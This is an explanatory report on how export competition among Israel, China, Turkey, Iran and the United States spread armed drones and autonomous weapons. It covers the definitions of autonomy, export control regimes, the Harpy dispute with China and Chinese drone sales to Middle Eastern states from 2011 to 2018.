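# How competition among drone exporters spreads autonomous weapons to many states

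## What armed drones, autonomous weapons and export controls are

An armed drone is a reusable uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Few states have the industry to design either from scratch, but many own armed drones because a handful of exporters (chiefly Israel, China, Turkey, Iran and the United States) sell them or give them to allies.

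The spread of armed drones depends partly on sellers, who compete on price, delivery time and how few conditions they attach. It otherwise depends largely on export controls, the national laws and international agreements that governments use to restrict what their own companies sell. Autonomous functions spread the same way, since they mostly reach buyers as software inside drones or munitions already on the market.

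### The weapons

Most sizeable armed drones sold for export are medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) aircraft, which are about as large as a light aeroplane and can fly for a day or so at several thousand metres. A crew on the ground watches video from the aircraft and fires its small guided bombs or missiles, and the aircraft then returns to base. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 is at the cheap end of the class. It costs about $5 million, carries about 150 kg and flies up to roughly 300 km from the crew's radio station. An American MQ-9 Reaper costs about $30 million and carries more than ten times the load, and its crew can control it by satellite from another continent.

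A loitering munition circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then destroys itself in the attack. The American Switchblade 300, which a soldier carries in a backpack and fires from a tube, had a range of about 10 km in its original version and cost roughly $50,000. The much larger Israeli Harpy, on sale since the 1990s, launches from a truck and searches for enemy radars far behind the front.

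One-way attack drones make a single flight into a target, usually at coordinates that the crew sets before launch. Iran's Shahed-136 is the best-known example. Most estimates put its range near 2,000 km and its production cost between $20,000 and $50,000, though a foreign buyer may pay several times that. In its basic form it does not search for targets, so it threatens power stations and airfields more than moving vehicles. A camera and suitable software make it harder to distinguish from a loitering munition. Newspapers call both "kamikaze drones".

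All these prices are rough. Governments rarely publish contracts, and a contract usually bundles the aircraft with ground stations, weapons and training.

### Autonomy, function by function

An aircraft may fly itself for hours while a person still makes every decision about force, so it helps to split autonomy into the separate jobs that software can take over. Suppose reconnaissance finds a column of armoured vehicles on a road behind the front line, and a unit sends small attack drones against it while the defender jams radio signals.

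A strike by a drone with no autonomy is labour-intensive. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people for one small drone hitting one target in Ukraine. Each drone has a pilot, and the crew also includes an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. They all rely on the radio link, and if jamming cuts it, the drone crashes or drifts away.

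Navigation software flies the drone to the road without a pilot at the controls, and better versions do so without satellite positioning. The commander has still chosen the column, and the pilot still chooses the vehicle, so the link between pilot and drone has to work when the drone arrives.

Target recognition software compares the camera image with stored examples and marks shapes on the pilot's screen that resemble armoured vehicles. The pilot can ignore the marks, but may have little time to question them when watching several screens under fire.

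With terminal guidance, a weapon steers itself over the last stretch of its flight. Once the pilot marks a vehicle, the weapon homes in on it even if the link to the pilot fails. The pilot chooses the target but may lose the chance to call off the attack, for instance if an ambulance pulls up beside the vehicle.

With autonomous target selection, software chooses the target instead of a person. The commander sets a stretch of road, a time limit and a type of object, then releases the drone, and the software searches for and attacks whatever matches. Nobody knows at launch which vehicle the drone will hit, or whether it will belong to the column.

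The remaining function is coordination, in which software assigns each drone in a group a different vehicle to strike. It can be combined with any of the arrangements above. The American company Anduril describes its Altius drones as working in teams under a single operator, and the drones can recognise and track targets on their own. But according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on the national security law website Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to strike.

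In this report, an autonomous weapon is one that selects its own targets. Terminal guidance alone does not qualify, but adding target selection to it can be a short step because both use the same camera and much of the same recognition software. Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate with full autonomy and count as semi-autonomous only because of the doctrine and policy of the force that fields them. This matters for exports because a buyer receives the weapon and its software but writes its own doctrine.

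### Where the American and Red Cross definitions part

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. The category includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person watches and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to another common set of terms, in which the human is "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones.

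The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same wording. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. The ICRC adds that sensor readings must trigger the strike by matching a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence. Autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a target defined beforehand, does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

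The ICRC and the American directive differ most clearly on mines. The ICRC considers a mine a crude autonomous weapon because pressure or movement sets it off and nobody chooses the victim. The directive does not cover mines.

The US directive is harder to apply to groups of targets. An operator who chooses a particular formation of tanks has selected the target, and a missile that finds its own tank within that formation stays semi-autonomous, but choosing only a model of tank does not count as selecting a specific target. The directive also classes missiles that lock on only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of drones sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier and that has scattered by the time they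 arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may attack the tanks one by one. On the ICRC's test, the drones appear to count as autonomous, because the person who launched them no longer knows which object will trigger the strike, or where, and the drones select targets using a generalised profile.

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people, and that restricts the rest. The directive bans nothing outright but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Foreign sales go through the department's ordinary technology-security and disclosure reviews. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. CSIS argued that the new version should count software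 that assigns targets to many drones as a weapon system itself. The ICRC's definition excludes software that only advises a human commander.

Diplomats have been working on a common wording since 2014 under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their expert group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target". A mine would hardly meet the added requirement to "identify" a target. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 states had agreed, when the text was not yet public. The group's mandate was to prepare elements of an instrument, without settling whether that instrument would be a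 treaty.

### How a sale works

A purchase usually starts with a defence ministry and a manufacturer, but the manufacturer cannot lawfully ship anything until its own government grants an export licence. In the United States, the State Department controls exports of military drones under the Arms Export Control Act, and officials must consider whether a sale would feed an arms race, destabilise a region or help the buyer develop weapons of mass destruction. The same law forbids the buyer from transferring the weapons without American permission, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains. American officials later check how the buyer uses the weapons, and the State Department has also required periodic consultations about the use of the largest drones. Licences from other exporting countries may carry few or none of these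 conditions.

A buyer short of cash may borrow from the seller's government or one of its state banks, so a seller with generous credit can win a sale over a competitor with a better aircraft.

A buyer needs months or years after delivery to turn armed drones into a usable capability. Pilots, sensor operators and mechanics need months of training, and some buyers rely on the maker's staff in the meantime. The guided bombs usually come from the same supplier or a close partner, under separate licences. The fleet also needs new engines, cameras and software updates for as long as it flies. The seller, or a third country that makes a critical part, can ground the aircraft by cutting off these supplies.

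The gap is much narrower for one-way attack drones. They need no runway, no recovery and few skilled crew. The buyer may also get drawings and a production line along with the first batch, and after that, refusing to send more drones has little effect.

### What the control bodies cover

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is the agreement that applies most directly to large drones. The United States and six other countries founded it in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and its aim later expanded to cover delivery of chemical and biological weapons. Its 35 partners agree on common guidelines, apply them through their own laws and tell one another when they refuse an export. The MTCR is not a treaty, and *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) stresses that it depends on voluntary compliance.

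Category I of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) control list covers complete missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems. The MTCR guidelines set "a strong presumption to deny" such exports whatever their purpose, a rule usually called the strong presumption of denial. Partner states may approve these exports only on rare occasions, and they may not export factories for Category I systems at all. Category II includes any other drone with a range of 300 km or more, however small its load, and governments have much more freedom to approve these exports. The United States loosened its interpretation of these rules for slower drones in 2020 and went further in 2025.

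A Reaper falls in Category I. The TB2 and the Shahed-136 carry far too little payload for Category I, so both fall in Category II. A short-range munition like the Switchblade 300 meets neither category's range threshold. The regime uses range and payload as criteria because it began as a control on nuclear delivery systems. A weapon's category does not depend on whether it selects its own targets.

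The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and has 42 participating states, is a similar agreement covering conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its participants keep common lists of items that need an export licence, including drones and munitions, and report some of their deliveries to each other. The arrangement has no presumption of denial and is not legally binding, and each government decides which exports to license.

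The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, is legally binding on the more than 110 states that have joined it. A party must refuse a sale that would breach a UN embargo, or that it knows would be used to commit genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases it must assess the risk of serious violations and refuse if that risk is overriding. The exporting state makes this assessment itself, and the treaty creates no court or inspectorate to review it. The ICRC considers that the treaty applies to trade in autonomous weapons as it does to other arms.

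UN arms embargoes have the widest legal reach, because Security Council decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind every member state. But they apply only to named countries or armed groups, and any of the five permanent members can veto a new one.

| State | MTCR | Wassenaar Arrangement | Arms Trade Treaty | UN arms embargoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Outside; pledged in 1992 to follow the guidelines | Outside | Party since 2020 | Must comply; holds a veto |
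| Turkey | Partner | Participant | Signed, not ratified | Must comply |
| Israel | Outside; follows the guidelines | Outside; models its lists on Wassenaar's | Signed, not ratified | Must comply |
| Iran | Outside | Outside | Not signed | Must comply; itself the target of restrictions |
| United States | Founding partner | Participant | Signed; announced in 2019 that it would not ratify | Must comply; holds a veto |

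China's 1992 promise is political, and the Congressional Research Service notes press and expert reports that China exports Category I drones despite it. Israel likewise follows the guidelines by its own decision, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran's entry is the most contested. Older Security Council sanctions, including a ban on Iranian arms exports, came back into effect in September 2025, but Iran, Russia and China reject them as invalid.

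## 1990–2010: Israel sells drones widely and the United States holds back

For two decades after 1990, states that wanted military drones usually bought unarmed ones with cameras from Israel. Israel's share of world drone deliveries rose from 8.5% in 1985–89 to nearly 80% in 2005–09, while the American share fell from two thirds to about an eighth, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) figures in Business Standard's *India tops list of drone-importing nations*. SIPRI measures deliveries by military value rather than price.

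Israel also sold the Harpy, a loitering munition that found and attacked radars without a person choosing the targets. China bought this autonomous weapon in 1994, thirteen years before any state exported an armed drone.

### Why Israel exported

Israel lost many aircraft to anti-aircraft missiles in the 1973 war, and its defence officials wanted a way to locate missile batteries before pilots flew near them. Drones that sent back live video did this job in Lebanon in 1982. The companies that built them sold first to Israel's own forces, which did not buy enough to keep the production lines busy. "We exist because of the international market," a marketing manager at the state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) told the Associated Press, as Goldenberg reported in *Israel leads global drone exports as demand grows* (2013). IAI then had 49 drone customers and intended to export 80% of the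 drones it made.

The rest of Israel's arms industry also depended on exports. Eilam (2007), in *Defense Export Control in 2007*, estimated that 80% of the industry's development and production was for export and 20% for the Israeli military, a ratio he thought no other arms exporter matched. He attributed this mainly to a fall in the military's local-currency budget for new equipment, which led the government to push foreign sales harder. Exports also helped the industry keep its technological edge, on which Israel's own forces relied.

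Israel placed few limits on who could buy its arms. Eilam lists Chile under Pinochet and South Africa under apartheid among the buyers, and Israeli weapons reached Sri Lanka before the two countries had diplomatic relations. When other exporters set up export control regimes in the 1980s and 1990s, Israel discussed joining but put off the decision. It later declared that it would follow the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) without becoming a member.

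The consulting firm Frost & Sullivan estimated that Israel exported $4.6 billion worth of drones and related equipment between 2005 and 2012, compared with $2–3 billion for the United States. The firm relied on announced contracts because manufacturers do not publish sales figures. Israel's exports varied widely from year to year. They were worth $150 million in 2008 and $979 million in 2010, according to Cohen's *Israel is world's largest exporter of drones, study finds* (2013). India got its first Israeli drones in 1998 and had received 176 by 2014. Canada and Australia rented Israeli drones for the war in Afghanistan. By early 2014, about 50 of the 70-odd states with military drones had received drones or drone technology from Israel, according to Dobbing and Cole's *Israel and the Drone Wars* (2014), a report for the campaign group Drone Wars UK.

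Outside observers believed almost all of these aircraft were used only for surveillance. Israel's own forces had been firing missiles from drones since about 2004, but Israeli officials did not admit it until the military censor lifted a gag order in July 2022, according to Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026). That secrecy must have made it awkward to advertise armed versions.

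### The Harpy

IAI first tested the Harpy in 1989. A crew launches it from a truck behind the front, and it flies to a chosen area and circles there. According to Flight International, when its sensor detects a radar's emissions, the Harpy dives on the source with a 32 kg warhead. An ordinary anti-radar missile arrives fast and from a predictable direction, so a radar crew can switch off until the danger has passed. The Harpy can stay overhead for hours, so a radar crew must either leave the radar off all that time or risk an attack.

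The Harpy's launch crew chooses an area but not a specific radar, and the weapon may attack any hostile radar that switches on there. This makes it an autonomous weapon under the definitions of both the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Pentagon. Its target profile is unusually narrow because it responds only to certain radio signals. Working military radars are easier to tell from civilian objects than vehicles are, but the sensor gives no information about who is near the antenna.

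China was the best-documented buyer. By 1999 it had reportedly received about 100 Harpies for $55–70 million (Shichor, 2005, *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China*), or about $550,000–700,000 each. Flight Daily News reported that Turkey and India had also bought the weapon by the time of the 2005 dispute. South Korea bought it too.

Few others followed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted 22 Israeli transfers of loitering munitions of all types between 1995 and 2023, more than from any other supplier. According to its data, summarised in JNS's *Israel the world leader in kamikaze drone sales, study finds*, international interest became strong only after Azerbaijan used such weapons successfully in the 2020 Karabakh war. An autonomous weapon was therefore on sale for some 25 years without spreading quickly. The Harpy was specialised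 for use against enemies with radar-guided air defences, and most states had no pressing need for such a weapon.

### The dispute over China's Harpies, 2004–05

Washington had already persuaded Israel, in July 2000, to cancel a contract to sell China the Phalcon, an airborne early-warning aircraft. Israel later agreed to pay China $350 million in compensation. The Harpy contract was older and much smaller. Israel had reported it to the United States, which disliked the sale but did not explicitly object. The Harpy contained no American parts, so American re-export rules gave Washington no obvious legal control over it.

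The matter became public in July 2002, when the *Washington Times* reported Harpies at a Chinese exercise in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan. In January 2003 Israel suspended talks on new arms exports to China at the United States' request. Later that year, according to Shichor, it agreed to renew China's stock of Harpy spare parts and told Washington. Components from China probably reached Israel in August 2004. By December the Pentagon had concluded that IAI planned to upgrade the weapons rather than repair them.

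Switching off a radar was the main defence against the Harpy, and American officials feared sensors that could find the radar anyway. The improved model that Flight International described had a camera as well as the radar receiver, and a data link through which soldiers on the ground could assign each munition a target. The disputed version would thus have given people more control over the choice of target than the one China already owned. The American complaints in the press concerned Taiwan, the safety of US forces and Israel's candour, and did not mention autonomy.

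Israel regarded the work as after-sales service under a 1990s contract that predated its promises after the Phalcon affair, but the United States regarded it as a new deal that needed American approval. Amos Yaron, the director general of Israel's defence ministry, told a parliamentary committee that Israel had broken no American law. According to an Israeli newspaper report that DefenceTalk carried, he had also refused a Chinese request for seven more kits in 2004.

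Washington put pressure on Israel by suspending cooperation on the Joint Strike Fighter, now the F-35, and demanding details of more than 60 recent Israeli security deals with China. The House of Representatives also passed a provision to bar the Pentagon for five years from buying anything from companies that transferred arms to China, as Arms Control Today's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales* reported. The Harpy work was worth very little to Israel compared with what it stood to lose.

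Accounts differ on how Israel and the United States settled their dispute over China's Harpy drones. In May 2005 the Globes article *Harpy UAV compromise with US* reported that Israel would not upgrade the drones and that the United States had dropped its demand that Israel confiscate them. A month later *Haaretz* reported that Israel would keep the components and expected to compensate China. On 16 August the two governments announced an agreement on future sales. Israel's ambassador in Washington described its principle as "mutual consultation", and the Pentagon's spokesman said it gave the United States no veto, according to *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales*. FlightGlobal reported that the list of sensitive countries was said to include India as well as China, and that one industry source called exports to some markets "almost impossible" under the new rules.

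Israel then tightened its controls. American officials had complained that one ministry both promoted arms exports and licensed them. In 2006 the defence ministry set up a separate licensing division, now the Defense Export Control Agency, and a new export control law took effect at the end of 2007. The law covers dual-use goods and intangible transfers such as know-how, and involves the foreign ministry in every licensing review. Officials had begun drafting the bill before the dispute, so the dispute was not the only cause. The licensing agency stayed inside the defence ministry, although the Americans would have preferred the foreign ministry to outrank the defence ministry in export decisions.

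None of this recovered the weapons. Shichor thought China still had most or all of its Harpies and would eventually build its own version if it had not already. China has since displayed the ASN-301, an anti-radar loitering munition that has a similar triangular wing and also launches from a truck. The public evidence that China copied the Harpy is the resemblance between the two systems. *The Harpy UAV Affair*, a post on an Indian internet forum, offers weak evidence by comparing launchers shown on Chinese state television with Israeli ones. Copying is still plausible because China had owned about 100 Harpies for years and had the engineers to study them.

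Israel had less hold over China than suppliers usually have over buyers of armed drones, because a Harpy stays in its launch container until its only flight and needs no steady flow of engines and spares. Refusing the upgrade kept China's stock at the standard of the 1990s but could not undo what China had learned from it. American pressure worked as far as it did because Israel depended on American aid and technology. The United States had no comparable leverage over China, which was about to become an exporter itself.

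### American restraint

The United States could have led this market. Documents published by the National Security Archive confirm that the US Predator drone descended from designs Abraham Karem, a former Israeli aeronautical engineer, produced in the 1980s. The US Air Force first fired a live Hellfire missile from a Predator on 21 February 2001, at a stationary tank in Nevada. On 7 October that year, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, a crew working from a car park at Central Intelligence Agency headquarters in Virginia fired a Hellfire from a Predator in combat.

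The United States first exported an armed drone six years later, in 2007, when Britain received two Reapers. Other close allies at first got the aircraft without weapons. Italy flew unarmed Predators from 2005 and won American approval to arm its Reapers in 2015, but its own financial and political delays kept armed Reapers out of service until late 2023. France flew unarmed Reapers from 2014 and carried out its first drone strike in December 2019. Britain was therefore the only foreign operator of armed American drones for about twelve years.

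The MTCR explains much of the American restraint, because its strong presumption of denial applies to the Reaper. American manufacturers also had less reason to fight the rules than their Israeli competitors would have had, because their own government bought drones in large numbers during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Goldenberg found that they lobbied for looser export rules only once the defence budget began to shrink.

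Critics thought the policy reduced American influence and achieved little. CNAS (2017) argued that Washington had prioritized limiting proliferation over helping its partners and shaping how other states used drones, and that China sold wherever the United States refused. Around 2010, though, the restraint still had some effect, because a government that wanted an armed drone but could not build one had almost nowhere to buy it. The American and Israeli industries led the field, the United States sold armed drones to one country, and Israel's exports were unarmed as far as outsiders could tell.

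### What analysts expected

In 2013 forecasters agreed that the drone market would grow but differed on how fast. Some analysts expected military demand to quadruple in a decade, while the Teal Group, an aerospace consultancy, projected that world spending would less than double, from $6.6 billion to $11.4 billion by 2022. Frost & Sullivan's analyst expected Israel to keep its advantage as long as it supplied capable aircraft and good support. Industry observers thought the threat to Israel would come from American companies freed of export rules. Goldenberg's survey of the trade mentions Italy, Germany and South Africa as other exporters, but not China or Turkey.

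Political scientist Sarah Kreps came closer in *Drone Proliferation*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in 2014. She pointed to the armed drones that China and Iran were advertising, and judged cross-border attacks highly likely in the Middle East, the Caucasus, Africa and East Asia. The first three regions have since seen many cross-border drone strikes. She did not single out Turkey either, which within a decade was selling more armed drones than any other country.

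### Israel's exports since 2010

IAI developed the Harpy into the Harop, which carries a camera and a data link. An operator watches the video, picks a fixed or moving target and orders the attack. India and Azerbaijan bought it. The Harop can attack many more kinds of target than the Harpy, but it has less autonomy in choosing them. Buyers wanted to hit vehicles and guns, which are much harder to recognise automatically than a radar signal.

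Israel has also sold armed MALE drones to at least one ally. In 2022, after years of public argument, Germany decided to arm the Heron TP aircraft it obtains from IAI, and crews trained on them in Israel. Morocco is Israel's largest customer in Africa. Small Wars Journal's *Africa's Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026) cites a dataset by the magazine *Military Africa* that attributes 325 drones on the continent to Israel, 176 of them in Morocco. The total includes both small and large aircraft and gives little indication of how many carry weapons. Morocco also flies Turkish Bayraktar TB2s and Chinese Wing Loong IIs, so buying from Israel has not kept it from using other suppliers.

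India remains Israel's main arms customer and took 56% of its arms exports in 2021–25, according to SIPRI figures reported in Daily Excelsior's *Israel surpasses UK as 7th largest global arms exporter*. Part of that trade has moved to production in India. The Israeli company Elbit Systems and the Indian conglomerate Adani opened a joint factory in Hyderabad in 2018 to make parts for the Hermes 900 drone, and later assembled whole aircraft there. Such ventures help Israeli firms sell to countries that prefer domestic suppliers, and they give the buyer workers who can build drones.

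Israel's defence exports have grown greatly, but drones make up a small share that varies from year to year. The table uses the Israel Ministry of Defense's annual announcements: *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2023), its 2025 release of the same title and *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026). The last column is the total multiplied by the drone share.

| Year | New defence export contracts | Share for drones | Rough value of drone contracts |
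|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $12.5 billion | 25% | $3.1 billion |
| 2024 | $14.8 billion | 1% | $0.15 billion |
| 2025 | $19.2 billion | 4% | $0.8 billion |

These figures count signed contracts, and deliveries may follow years later. About half the value comes from deals of $100 million or more, so a few large orders can noticeably change the drone share from one year to the next. The ministry's categories also leave it unclear whether loitering munitions count as drones or missiles. Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Defense Exports Update* (2026) gives exports of $5.8 billion for 2015, which makes the increase over the decade a little over threefold, rather than the fourfold the ministry claims.

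The ministry is aiming for more than $20 billion in defense exports in 2026. Its director general announced the target in November at a conference for the export control agency's twentieth anniversary, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel targets $20 billion in defense exports by next year*. Officials there also reported that 200 new exporters had registered and that licensing times had fallen by dozens of days. The agency, formed after the Harpy affair, must now speed up exports as well as check them. In December another official projected $100 billion over five years, which would mean little growth beyond the 2026 target.

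Turkey and China overtook Israel in armed drone exports. In the CNAS data for 1995–2023, Turkey made 47 transfers of armed drones and China 34, and Israel was not among the top four suppliers. Turkish and Chinese companies built their trade on selling cheap, complete armed aircraft, often to governments that had never owned one. Israel's best-selling category is missiles, rockets and air defence, which made up 48% of its new contracts in 2024 and 29% in 2025. SIPRI's *Global arms flows jump nearly 10 per cent as European demand soars* (2026) links Israel's growing share of the world arms trade to demand for air defence systems. Some of that demand comes from states that need protection against other exporters' drones.

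## 2011–2018: China sells armed drones to states the United States refused

Before 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Between 2011 and 2019 another 18 states obtained them, and 11 of them bought from China. These counts come from Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann's 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article, *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*. Over the same years the United States exported armed drones only to France.

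By 2011 China was negotiating drone sales with Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. Its later buyers included Egypt, Jordan, Iraq and Saudi Arabia. Like the UAE, these four countries were security partners of the United States and bought most of their other weapons from the West.

### The aircraft, their prices and the terms

Two state-owned groups make most of the armed drones that China exports. The China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), the main contractor for the Chinese space programme, builds the CH series (for *Cai Hong*, "rainbow"). A Chengdu subsidiary of the Aviation Industry Corporation of China builds the Wing Loong. Crews on the ground fly these aircraft and choose their targets, so the aircraft are not autonomous weapons. The figures below come from *The Sky's the Limit*, Madhavan's study for the Takshashila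 Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru.

| Model | Maximum take-off weight | Payload | Longest flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CH-3 | 640 kg | 80 kg | 12 hours |
| CH-4B | 1,330 kg | 345 kg | 40 hours |
| Wing Loong I | 1,100 kg | 200 kg | 20 hours |
| Wing Loong II | 4,200 kg | 480 kg | 32 hours |

The Wing Loong II's payload is 20 kg below the MTCR's 500 kg threshold for Category I. China says its export models fall just under that threshold, so selling them would not break its 1992 promise to follow the guidelines.

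On average, the Chinese aircraft could not fly as high or carry as much as American ones, and they could not connect to American or European communication systems, as The Economist's *The growing appetite for armed drones in the Middle East* reported in 2019. Older versions had no satellite link, so they had to stay within radio range of their ground stations. Newer ones had a link, but only to Chinese satellites.

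Price estimates vary enormously, mainly because some cover only the aircraft and others a whole package. Madhavan puts a CH-4 or Wing Loong II at $1–2 million, a Predator at $4 million and a Reaper at $16 million, though other estimates for the Reaper are nearly twice as high. Package prices are much higher. According to VOA's *Chinese Armed Drones Now Flying Across Mideast Battlefields*, CASC said in 2018 that it had sold more than 30 CH-4s since 2014 for over $700 million, or about $23 million per aircraft, including its share of ground stations, weapons and support. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *United Arab Emirates MQ-9B Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2020) put an American offer of up to 18 armed drones at $2.97 billion, or $165 million each. That is about seven times as much, but it is for a larger and newer aircraft with costly radars and sensors, and the figure is an estimate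 for Congress rather than a signed price. The analysts VOA consulted thought a Chinese model might cost half as much as its American counterpart, or less.

Madhavan reports that China also let buyers pay in instalments or in commodities such as minerals. It attached few conditions on use, and Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general, saw it as a selling point that China did not "make demands over other governments' status and internal policies". The American export policy of 2015 required buyers to follow international humanitarian and human rights law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. The United States could stop supplying parts and ammunition to a buyer that broke the rules. Even France at one point needed American permission to deploy its Reapers.

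China kept some potential leverage of its own, since its customers depended on it for missiles, spare parts and satellite links. Popular Science's *Iraq Flies Chinese-Made Drones* reported what looked like Chinese support crew in the background of an Iraqi defence ministry video from October 2015.

### How much time the refusals bought

The United States' reasons for refusing varied by buyer. American officials feared that governments might lose control of the drones, or use them against protesters or Israel. The MTCR was also an obstacle. A congressional aide told The Washington Times (2015) that the United States refused Jordan to preserve Israel's military superiority in the region, a commitment unrelated to missile control.

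The table shows what is publicly known about four Middle Eastern buyers. The last column gives the time from the American refusal to the first Chinese delivery.

| State | Request to Washington | American answer | Chinese order | First Chinese delivery | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | Spring 2014, for the unarmed Predator XP | Refused, 28 October 2014 | Talks in 2015; order date not public | 2016 | 14–26 months |
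| Iraq | Predators; date not public | Refused or never concluded; date not public | Date not public | Early 2015 | Unknown |
| Saudi Arabia | No dated request on record | No dated refusal on record | 2014 | 2015 | Cannot be measured |
| UAE | Predator deal under discussion by 2011 | Unarmed version only, 2013 | Talks by 2011; order date not public | 2015 | About 2 years |

Jordan's case is the best documented. In spring 2014 General Atomics, the maker of the Predator and Reaper, applied for a licence to market the Predator XP in Jordan, an export version that could carry cameras but no weapons. The US government formally refused on 28 October, according to UAS Vision's *No Predators for Jordan*, while Jordan was flying combat missions against Islamic State in the American-led coalition. In 2015 a Republican congressman, Duncan Hunter, wrote to President Obama that Chinese representatives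 were in Jordan to discuss an "urgent sale" of armed drones, according to Defense Update's *Jordan is Seeking to Aquire Chinese Armed Drones*. China delivered six armed CH-4B drones in 2016.

Defense Industry Daily's *UAE Tie-Up Introduces the RQ-1 Predator XP* reports that General Atomics announced a memorandum with an Emirati company in 2011 to offer the Predator XP. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *UAE Wants Predator Export Model* describes a 2013 deal for five aircraft without the wing attachments that hold weapons. The United States would not supply an armed version, so the UAE also bought armed Wing Loongs. Drone Wars UK dates the first to 2015 and records the larger Wing Loong II at an Emirati base in October 2017. The two-year interval in the table is counted from the 2013 contract, on the assumption that it marks the refusal. Counting from the 2011 memorandum would double the interval,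 but China was already negotiating with the UAE that year.

Iraq's turn to China is harder to date. Good Authority, a political science site, lists Iraq among the states whose requests the Obama administration denied, while South China Morning Post's *China fills gap left by US in Middle East military drone market* reports only that Iraq failed to complete a deal for Predators. If Iraq turned to China after Islamic State took Mosul in June 2014, it waited less than a year. The evidence of a refusal is weaker still for Saudi Arabia, which Good Authority names as a Chinese customer but not as a state that Washington had turned down. Saudi Arabia may only have expected a refusal.

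The two-year figure probably overstates the effect of the refusals, because an American sale would have taken time too. By February 2015, at least 20 months after its deal with the UAE, General Atomics had not yet exported a Predator XP. If Washington had approved Jordan's aircraft in October 2014, then after a similar wait they would have arrived in mid-2016, about when the Chinese ones came. This estimate is crude, because later deliveries of a new model usually go faster than the first, but refusal seems to have delayed Jordan in getting a large drone by months at most.

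The refusals denied these states the better aircraft and kept the United States from supplying the weapons they fired, but the United States also lost any say over how its partners used armed drones. In April 2018 an Emirati crew used a Chinese drone to kill Saleh al-Samad, a senior Houthi official, in the Yemeni city of Hodeida. American policy had also left the UAE with a mixed fleet. AIN's *STOL Predator/Sky Guardian Variant Attracts Emirati Interest* (2023) reports that the Wing Loong IIs proved unsatisfactory and had to operate with the unarmed American Predators. The United States had sold the Predators without weapons to avoid arming the UAE, but they were thus helping Chinese drones carry out armed missions.

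According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, members of Congress from both parties asked the Trump administration in 2017 to approve Reaper sales to Jordan and the UAE, partly to keep them from turning to China. Both countries already owned Chinese armed drones, so by the time American policy changed, there was little argument left for refusing. The State Department approved the $2.97 billion sale to the UAE in November 2020, but the Biden administration then paused it. In November 2026, Drone Wars UK described the UAE as still pressing for the aircraft.

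### What two statistical studies found

Four cases cannot show whether China changed the overall pattern of who acquired armed drones. Two studies examined that question using data on many countries.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, compiled the first systematic dataset on the spread of military drones, armed and unarmed, to test whether states' interests or their capacity better explained it. States facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drone programmes than mixed regimes, which combine features of the two. Technological capacity strongly predicted which states obtained the most sophisticated aircraft. That fits a period when a government that wanted an armed drone generally had to be able to build one.

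*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) narrowed the question to armed drones and extended the data to cover 1994 to 2019. It examined whether states pursued armed drones and whether they obtained them. The explanatory variables included form of government, security threats such as terrorism, and whether a state was seeking higher international status. Security threats were a factor, and status-seeking states were more likely to pursue the weapons.

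From 1994 to 2010, a state's form of government had no significant effect on whether it pursued or obtained armed drones. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were more than four times as likely as democracies to pursue them and more than eight times as likely to acquire them. Both differences were statistically significant, and the study attributes them to China's entry into the market. Nine of the 11 states that bought armed drones from China were non-democracies in the year they bought them.

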